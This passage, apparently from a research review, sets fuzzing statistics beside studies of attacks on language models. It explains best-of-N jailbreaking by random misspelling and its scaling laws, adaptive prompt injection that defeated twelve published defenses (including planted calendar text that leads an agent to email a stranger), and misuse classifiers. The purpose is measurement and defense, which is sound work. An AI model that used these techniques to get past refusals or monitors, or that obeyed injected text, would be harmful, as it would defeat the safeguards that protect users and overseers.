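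The program's remaining risk depends on how many bugs it started with. With 20 bugs at each level of rarity instead of one, the defender would fix about 115, and an attacker with an equal budget would still expect to find six or seven more, of which the attacker may need only one if it is serious enough.

In a larger example from Böhme and Falk, Google stops finding bugs on 25,000 machines, runs 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. They estimate that an attacker with five million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another in a month, and that one with 250 million machines would find at most five. The 15% looks too low, because if a hundredfold increase in effort adds five bugs, a doubling should add about 0.75 of a bug on average. Their main point holds, since an attacker would still need hundreds of millions of machines to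 match Google's five bugs. But the example extrapolates far beyond their measurements, which mostly covered increases of 8 to 256 times.

Bugs that the defender has found but not yet fixed have no such protection. By the first law, if one machine took a year to find a bug, 365 machines can find it in about a day.

### When a different searcher changes the odds

The defender's advantage lasts only while the attacker's chances of triggering each bug match the defender's. In the ten-bug program, a defender would need about ten billion inputs to find the rarest bug. Suppose an attacker builds a fuzzer that understands the program's file format and finds that bug in about 10,000 inputs. The defender's first million inputs would almost certainly have missed it.

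When Böhme and Falk asked for reactions on Twitter, one practitioner, Cornelius Aschermann, replied that how hard a bug is to find is not fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can cut the effort by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk agreed that fuzzing needs smarter tools more than extra machines. The exponential rise in effort therefore applies to scaling up one method, and is a poor guide to how much a new method would find.

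The image libraries ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick had both been extensively fuzzed and audited before they joined OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and February 2018. Gaynor writes in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that the service found security problems within hours of each library joining, and more than 425 in total. Greater computing power, new fuzz targets and better error checks may all have contributed.

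A fuzzer cannot trigger a bug in code that its fuzz target never reaches. In 2024, Google used a fuzz target written by a language model to find a memory flaw that had probably been in the encryption library OpenSSL for two decades. According to The Hacker News (2024), Google said that the existing human-written targets could not have found it. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes serious vulnerabilities in other projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years. Language models that read code directly have also found flaws in heavily fuzzed programs.

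### OSS-Fuzz and the supply of new bugs

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz important open-source software for free. A project's developers write the fuzz targets and build instructions. The service rebuilds the project, usually once a day, and fuzzes the new build on Google's machines. It discards duplicate bugs. For each new bug, it shortens the input that triggers the bug and identifies the code changes that could have introduced it. Each report stays private until 30 days after a fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first.

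By September 2025, the service was fuzzing 1,311 projects. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Programming Language Matter?* that it has helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. They think a project is unlikely to go for long with almost no reports, and that such a record is probably a sign of a faulty setup or weak fuzz targets.

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how bug discovery changes over time, covering about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. By the 26th session, the share had fallen below 5%. It then settled at a median of 2.19% and declined only slightly over more than 2,000 sessions. At one session a day, that median means a session finds at least one bug about every six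 or seven weeks.

The steep early fall fits the exponential-cost law, but the long plateau doesn't. Going from one session to two doubles the total effort, while the 1,000th session adds only 0.1%. If the code never changed, the law would predict about 700 times fewer new bugs from session 1,000 than from session 2. Session 1,000 would then find a bug in roughly 0.03% of projects, but it actually found one in about 2%.

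New code explains most of the difference. In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme (2021) found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs. A new project typically produced two or three reports a day at first, then a steady three or four a week. In their data, the chance that a reported bug came from an identifiable code change rose from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred reports. By then, the fuzzer had found most of the old bugs it could reach and was mostly catching newly introduced ones.

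Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, traced the history of the faulty code. Of the 8,114 bugs they could trace, 47% were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. Reports became less frequent over time in 94.6% of projects, but excluding the older bugs lowered that share to 51.9%. So in nearly half of the projects, fuzzing was finding newly introduced bugs at a steady or rising rate.

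Coverage records also suggest that new code is a source of bugs. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage had changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39% of those that didn't. Coverage had fallen in 28% of the sessions with a bug, which they think probably reflects large additions of code that the fuzzer had not yet reached. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, the number of lines the fuzzer ran stayed about the same as the code grew, leaving more of the library untested.

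Ding and Le Goues found that many projects had long quiet periods broken by bursts of bug reports. Their data also support the idea that common bugs turn up first. Bugs the fuzzer hit so often that they blocked further testing took a median of 0.6 days to detect, compared with 3.3 days for others. An attacker with a fuzzer would presumably find these bugs quickly too, yet developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, three times as long as for other bugs.

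Estimates of how long bugs stay in the code vary widely. Ding and Le Goues found a median of five days from introduction to detection, counting from the code change at which OSS-Fuzz's own tests began to fail. Keller and colleagues found a median of 324 days from introduction to fix, counting from when developers wrote the faulty lines, which was often before the project used OSS-Fuzz. Both studies found that bugs are fixed quickly once they are known, with medians of 5.3 and two days respectively.

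If the longer estimate is right, most of the time an attacker has to find a bug passes before the defender knows about it. Google's latest addition to OSS-Fuzz mainly shortens the repair stage. In July, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that an AI agent would write patches for memory flaws in C and C++ projects. They argue that fuzzing remains worthwhile alongside AI code scanners because almost none of its reports are false alarms and scanning large projects continuously with the best models costs more than most can afford.

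Kato and colleagues tried to shorten the detection stage by predicting when developers had introduced a vulnerability. They studied 15 C and C++ projects, each with at least ten days on which developers had introduced a known vulnerability. Across the projects, this happened on 347 of 15,210 days with code changes, or about one in 44. In a simulation, the researchers added fuzzing sessions on the days their model flagged as risky. The most efficient strategy set the number of sessions by how many lines had changed, and used about 92 extra sessions for each vulnerability it detected. Adding the same typical number of sessions on every risky day took about 172.

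## Repeated random variation against model refusals

A fuzzer changes a program's inputs at random until the program fails. An attacker can get past a language model's refusals in a similar way, by sending many slightly altered copies of one forbidden question until the model answers. Questions that the model refuses more consistently take more attempts, just as rarer bugs do in fuzzing.

### Why a small change can undo a refusal

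A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. To teach a model to refuse, developers adjust its parameters using examples of harmful requests. This makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely, but the model can still write them. Like a learned classifier, the model relies on patterns learned from known cases, so a request with unfamiliar wording or spelling may get through.

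*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested random variation on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In one model without refusal training, an automated grader flagged about half of the answers to harmful requests. In the trained version, it flagged a few percent when random noise was added to the numerical form of each request, at a level Biroli had chosen to let some attacks through. A linear formula applied to the model's internal state just before it began to answer predicted much of how each variation would shift the odds of a harmful answer (R² of 0.69 on new data). A meaningless change to the input can therefore make a harmful answer more likely before the model starts writing.

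### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) turned this sensitivity into an attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program scrambles letters, capitalizes at random and alters some characters, but keeps the request readable. It sends the result to the target model and has GPT-4o grade the answer. It repeats this until it gets a harmful answer or has used N tries, without using earlier results to choose the next variation. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and checked every flagged answer by hand.

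With up to 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models. Asking once in plain wording worked on 0.6% of requests to Claude and none to Gemini. Most successes on GPT and Claude models came early. On GPT-4o, 100 tries per request succeeded on half of the requests and cost $9 in total, or about 11 cents per success.

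Varying the request matters more than repeating it. With 500 tries, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones, depending on the model. The attack also worked at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the choice of tokens, though its success rate fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again at the normal temperature, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. They also found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. The next successful prompt will probably look different, so a blocklist of past ones would help very little.

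Attackers can also combine random variation with another jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues put a long series of invented examples of a model complying in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This prefix alone worked on 6.3% of requests, but adding it to the random search cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274.

### Newer models

In the 2025 version of their paper, Hughes and colleagues report that the attack was similarly effective against o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. For 93% of the HarmBench requests, at least one of 1,000 random variations drew an answer that an automated grader flagged. With a different grader, the figure was 89%.

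The closest results for the strongest 2026 models come from somewhat different tests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play, to each of 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of judge models confirmed harmful answers in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Tree search, which rewrites its prompts after seeing the answers, succeeded on 8.5% of the requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5.

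These low rates don't show how well thousands of variations would work. If every request had a 0.17% chance of success on each try, 1,000 tries per request would succeed at least once on 82% of requests. But if a few weak requests account for nearly all the successes, more tries might add very little.

The random search by Timm and colleagues varied the combination of jailbreak techniques instead of the spelling, and it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for those two models would cost $14,000 or more.

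Published results for two recent models show how often prompt injection succeeds over repeated attempts, though these attacks are much stronger than random misspelling. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

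### Why the average follows a power law

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time instead of 63%. Such a shortfall usually occurs because some targets are much harder than others.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate in their tests roughly followed

−log(success rate) = a·N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the success rate is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of questions the model still refuses. Each tenfold increase in tries then divides that share by the same factor, 10^b. This is a power law, and it is much slower than the exponential fall that a constant chance would produce.

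Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the same data. They confirmed that for any one question, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries. But p, the chance of success on a single try, varies enormously between questions. As with common and rare bugs in fuzzing, N tries succeed mainly on questions with p above 1/N, so the share of questions where every try fails is roughly the share with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks by the same factor each time 1/N drops tenfold, the average failure rate across questions follows a power law.

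Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears only if the density of questions whose per-attempt success rate p is near 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Refusals by Llama 3 8B, a small open model, were an exception and disappeared faster than a power law would predict. This fits the explanation, because the attack succeeded on every question within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard questions.

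The requests that take the most tries are often the same for different models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by number of tries, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Forecasting with SABER

A power law makes it possible to estimate the effect of a large attack from a small one. Feng and colleagues call their method SABER, for scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk. They assume that the success chances of different questions follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N this gives

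success rate after N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).

- N is the number of tries per question.
- α describes how thinly questions are spread near a success chance of zero. A small α means many very hard questions and slow growth.
- β describes how thinly they are spread near a chance of one. With α fixed, a larger β makes questions harder on average.
- Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a whole number n, Γ(n) = (n − 1)!.

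Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but their formula implies the opposite.

With α = 0.5 and β = 5, the average chance of success on one try is α/(α+β), or about 9%. The factor Γ(5.5)/Γ(5) is about 2.18, and N^(−0.5) is 1/√N, so after 100 tries the model still refuses 2.18/10, or about 22%, of the questions. The table compares this with a constant 9% chance per try. The 10-try figure uses the paper's correction for small N, which replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2.

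| Tries per question | SABER, α = 0.5 and β = 5 | Constant 9% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 43% | 61% |
| 100 | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 93% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 98% | practically 100% |

The two columns diverge because, under the Beta distribution, each failed try at a question lowers the chance that the next will succeed. After 100 failures, that chance is 0.5/105.5, or about 0.5%. After 10,000, it is about one in 20,000.

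To use SABER, a tester makes perhaps 100 tries per question, counts the successes and finds the α and β that best fit the counts. The most accurate version then starts from the measured success rate and uses only α to extend the curve. In the example, going from 100 to 1,000 tries cuts the remaining refusals from 22% to 7%, a factor of √10.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, target model and grader. Their predictions for 1,000 tries, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each question's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04 points. That method gives a question with no successes in the first 100 tries a zero chance of success in later ones, so it underestimates how often large attacks succeed.

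For the four combinations that used random letter changes, SABER's average error was higher, at about 2.8 points. The largest error was on GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. The power-law forecasts by Hughes and colleagues, which extrapolated from 1,000 text tries to 10,000, had an average error of 4.4 points. They were consistently too low for the models that the attack eventually broke most often.

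Biroli's results suggest one reason for forecasts that are too low. On two small Qwen models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, and it showed no sign of leveling off. A rising exponent means that the share of questions still refused falls faster than a fixed power law predicts. Biroli replaced the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard questions. When fitted to at most 100 variations, the new distribution gave estimates of the share still refused at up to 10,000 that were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER's distribution. These results don't establish that either curve holds for frontier models with far more variations than were measured.

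### From slow growth to exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a stronger attack can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. They compared plain harmful requests with requests containing extra text that an optimization program had generated to defeat refusals. They call this prompt injection, although here the attacker adds the text to their own request. With weak added text or none, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded after k samples fell as a power law, C·k^(−ν). With strong added text, the share fell exponentially, as C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk), where C, ν and μ are constants fitted to the data.

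Their explanation is that a power law requires some questions on which the model almost never fails. If the added text gives even those questions a real chance of failure, the model will soon fail on all of them. For example, if the text raised every question's chance of failure to at least 1% per try, then after 1,000 tries the model would not yet have failed on at most 0.004% of questions, compared with 7% in the SABER example.

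The effect depends on the target model. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, departed sharply from a power law under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

Biroli doubts that the crossover reflects a change of law. Any test set has a hardest question, and once the attacker has enough tries to break it, the average falls exponentially because no harder questions remain. In Biroli's data, larger sets of questions moved the crossover to larger numbers of tries. That experiment used random noise, without the optimized text that Halder and colleagues studied, so it doesn't rule out their explanation. Repeating their attack with more questions would help test it, because the crossover should stay in about the same place if the text sets a minimum chance of failure.

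### False positives accumulate too

Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one false success on a question is 63% after 1,000 attempts and practically 100% after 10,000.

In Biroli's study, the grader Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of answers, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same answers. A blind human audit of one model's answers found that only 14% of those Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged. These figures imply that HarmBench wrongly flagged roughly 0.06% of all answers. If those errors were spread evenly, nearly half of all questions would have at least one harmless answer counted as a successful attack within 1,000 tries.

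Feng and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier for the 93% figure on GPT-4.1-mini, so the true rate may be noticeably lower. The same problem affects forecasts such as SABER's, which predict what the grader will flag and can do so accurately even when many of the flags are wrong.

Graders also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared graders with human labels on 596 answers. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. To address grader error, Franco required four of five judge models to agree, which confirmed as few as 15.5% of the initial flags in one set of attacks and 93.8% in another.

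Checking answers by hand removes false successes but can make the measured success rate too low. The program used by Hughes and colleagues could stop after wrongly marking an answer as a success. If a person later rejected that answer, the request counted as a failure, even though more tries might have succeeded. The team thinks this explains why success rates on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off.

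### What a rate limit can do

Limiting the number of tries helps most with the hardest questions. In the SABER example, a cap of 100 tries instead of 10,000 raises the share of questions the model keeps refusing from 2% to 22%, but attackers still get answers to the other 78%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues measured 41% success at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, so a cap of 100 would have prevented a little under half of the successes. On the Gemini models, where successes took more tries, it would have prevented 70% to 78%.

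A cap also has to apply to the attacker, not just the account. Reaching 95% success in the example takes about 1,900 tries per question. At 100 tries a day, that would take 19 days with one account, but an attacker with 19 accounts could do it in one day. A stronger starting prompt can also reduce the number of tries needed, which fell from 6,000 to 274 on Claude. Caps don't protect models whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can run those models on their own machines.

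Promptfoo's *Best-of-N Risk Amplification* recommends per-user and per-session limits and software that detects clusters of similar queries. Hundreds of misspelled copies of one question are easy to recognize as a group, even when no single copy matches a known attack. An attacker could respond by spreading the copies across accounts or rewording them more thoroughly, but each try would then take more effort.

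## Twelve published defenses for language models, retested

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported testing 12 published defenses for language models against attackers that, unlike best-of-N attackers, learn from their failed attempts. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

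### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

Designers often test a defense on a fixed set of attack texts that others have published. They run each text against the defended model and count the successes. The test takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it. But designers may also have used those texts, or similar ones, to build the defense, so a low attack success rate may only show that the defense detects old attacks.

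In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns how the defense works, watches how it responds and keeps revising until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues note that researchers repeatedly broke published defenses against doctored images in image classifiers, using variants of simple, known attacks. They consider current testing of language-model defenses worse than image-classifier testing was a decade ago, because testers reuse old prompts or run standard attack programs without adjusting them to the defense.

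The researchers tested eight of the 12 defenses on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which a language-model agent reads emails, calendars and files and acts through software tools. The attacker controls some of the text the agent reads. For example, when a user asks who is coming to an event, the attacker may have planted text in the calendar entry to make the agent email a stranger. AgentDojo then checks whether the agent sent the email. Its ready-made attack templates serve as the fixed test.

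### How the four kinds of attacker worked

The standard **gradient attack**, GCG, makes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to tune 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defense and consider such attacks unreliable. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found the same on a small open model in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), where GCG succeeded 24% of the time and the language-model method TAP 45%. GCG also took longer, about 1.5 hours per run compared with 0.6, and did no better than a version that picked tokens at random. Better algorithms may change this. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new ways to optimize such token strings, and the best reached 100% success on one of the 12 defenses, compared with 82% for the strongest existing method.

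In the **reinforcement learning** attack, the attacking model had 160 tries at each goal, in 32 sessions of five. It received the target's response and a score after each try. The model had no safety training, and the researchers gave it the methods section of the defense's paper.

**Evolutionary search** kept a varied pool of past attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro read some of them, with their scores, and wrote eight new attempts at a time. A second model rated each result from 1 to 10. The search stopped after 800 queries.

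More than 500 people entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked.

### What happened to each defense

Three of the defenses add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attackers got past both by presenting their goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Stressing the user's request doesn't stop this kind of attack. The third, RPO, adds wording that an optimization program tuned to resist jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack beat it on 98% of requests, and the gradient attack beat it on 96%.

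Three other defenses train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and in every case against StruQ, which targets prompt injection. Most of these attacks imitated system messages. The third defense is MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it, while attacks found by evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time.

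Four of the twelve defenses are filters that inspect text for signs of an attack: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Many of the attacks that passed them read like ordinary office notes.

The last two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel has a detector model repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. Reinforcement learning got past it every time with text that redefined the task but still let the model repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, the untrusted text must have caused them. Evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B when given no details of how the defense worked. When given full details, the search found attacks that told the agent to behave well when summarizing,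 and success rose to 95%.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, against the defenses tested on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a single template. The second-to-last row of the prompt defenses and filters can be compared with the first row, which has no added defense. For MetaSecAlign, the first row shows the result for the defense itself.

| Added defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, MetaSecAlign | Search, MetaSecAlign | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
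| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 5 | 96 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 | 1 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 14 | 4 | 99 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 6 | 94 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 4 | 95 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 0 | 64 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 4 | 82 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 0 | 84 | 71 |

Nasr and colleagues summarize attack success against the two AgentDojo prompting defenses as rising from as low as 1% with the fixed attack to above 95% with the search, but both rates varied by model. The 1% is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that held the fixed attack to 5% without an added defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting only lowered the fixed attack's success from 30% to 28%. On GPT-5 Mini, where the fixed attack never worked with any defense, the search succeeded 47% of the time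 against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

The defenses also added little work for the attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, every defense except PIGuard raised the median number of queries by fewer than 20. The medians exclude failed searches, but most searches stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries.

PIGuard held up best, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 74% with no defense. *Gandalf the Red*, which analyzed 279,000 attack prompts from a public game along with harmless use, found that protective instructions in a system prompt can also make a model less useful, even when it refuses no requests.

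Later tests by other teams also found large gaps. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and found leading defenses vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the original 12 defenses on a small open model, one of them under a slightly different name.

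The most successful fixed attack on each defense had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. This gap is smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, partly because the best of several fixed attacks is a stronger baseline than a single template.

### More tries or better tries

The table compares one fixed template with up to 800 tries, so some of the difference comes from the number of tries alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, separated that part from the rest. It used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, such as an assistant that must not reveal a previous user's password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw every earlier reply, while the defender started afresh each round.

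In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By round 15, the rates had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% and were still rising. (The conference abstract gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) The researchers also gave some attackers 15 tries without letting them see earlier attempts or replies. In three scenarios, these attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers that could see the history won 13. The sample is small, but it suggests feedback accounted for most of the gain.

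Memory helps the defender too. In another test on three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender forgot earlier rounds and in 31% when it remembered them. An attacker can remove this advantage by opening a new session for each try, unless the provider links the sessions.

Successful attacks were also fairly specific to their targets. When Jain and colleagues replayed them, the attacks worked 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% on other models. A fixed set of attacks collected on one model can therefore make another look safer than it is.

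### People against machines

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios. On each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But this compares one run of the search with as many as several hundred people. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people succeeded on fewer than the search did.

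Most of the competitors' submissions failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% succeeded with no defense and 0.4% with MELON. MELON therefore made this one scenario much harder for people but didn't stop them. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. These rates depend on who submitted and how often, so the rise doesn't show that PromptGuard helped attackers.

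Automated attackers have since caught up with human ones on at least some tests. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models while they were trained to resist it. On scenarios from a 2025 public competition, the model found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than human competitors had. Training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which is more than most attackers have. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that the model would not try. Jain and colleagues add that people can use strategies that safety-trained attacking models refuse.

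### What the attackers had that an outsider might lack

Nasr and colleagues report query counts but no dollar costs, because they weren't trying to measure effort. They also kept each defense's original type of test where they could, so a 100% success rate on jailbreak requests and a 96% rate on AgentDojo don't show which defense is weaker.

Some attackers had unusually good access. The search against filters used each filter's confidence score, which a deployed product might hide. The reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities that the target model assigned to particular words, and the gradient attack needed the model's internals. An outsider without this information would probably need more tries. The human competitors had none of it and weren't told which defenses were in use, but still produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON.

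The study doesn't cover the classifiers that companies use to guard frontier models against misuse. It also leaves out designs that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, because a fixed plan would block the attacks in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Defenses tested adaptively since then

He, Wang and colleagues designed a defense called RETA, which trains a model to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request. The training attacks come from a model rewarded for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded an average of 2.9% of the time on one small model and 3.8% on another. The strongest succeeded in three of 40 cases (7.5%), but with so few cases, the true rate could be near 20%. Under adaptive attack, the first model completed 56% of users' tasks, compared with 69% for MetaSecAlign, partly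 because it sometimes rejected information it needed.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. When GPT-Red then attacked it in the competition scenarios and could query it and revise its attacks, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. On sets of especially strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. A different attacker might do better, since GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red.

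*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of attacker matters. Attacks that people had written in a public arena worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used 16 agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the agents succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. With the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, they had no successes within 150 tries. The stronger attacker succeeded against three open-weight models in 99% of scenarios. The agents tried to make the models take harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model may resist less than harmful ones, and Google had switched off the protections outside the model.

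One simple defense outside the model did hold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to test nine setups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The defender knows the secrets and can list them all for the code to check, but can't list every possible attack. The check covers only what the model tells the user, so it would not stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a file.

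## Classifiers that guard frontier models against misuse

AI companies use classifiers to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks from their best models. These classifiers learn from examples, like many of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, but they have become much harder to break. Anthropic has published the most detail about its classifiers.

### Training a filter from written rules

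Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts from a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to allow and what to block. The system should allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but block help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers turn these rules into training data in four steps:

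1. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques writes new attacks.
4. The researchers add ordinary questions from contractors, so that the classifiers learn to leave those alone.

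Anthropic then trains two language models as classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the guarded model writes it, estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate gets too high. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new data.

A classifier that reads the model's answers has an advantage over a firewall. An attacker can word a question in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain certain technical details. The attacker can tell the model to disguise those details, but that usually makes the answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. The model normally got 74% right, but only 49% and 32% under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer.

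Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the classifiers. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they also increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

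### The public test

Anthropic first tested a prototype that refused many more harmless requests. Over two months, 183 people tried to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours, and at least 3,000. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a bug in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

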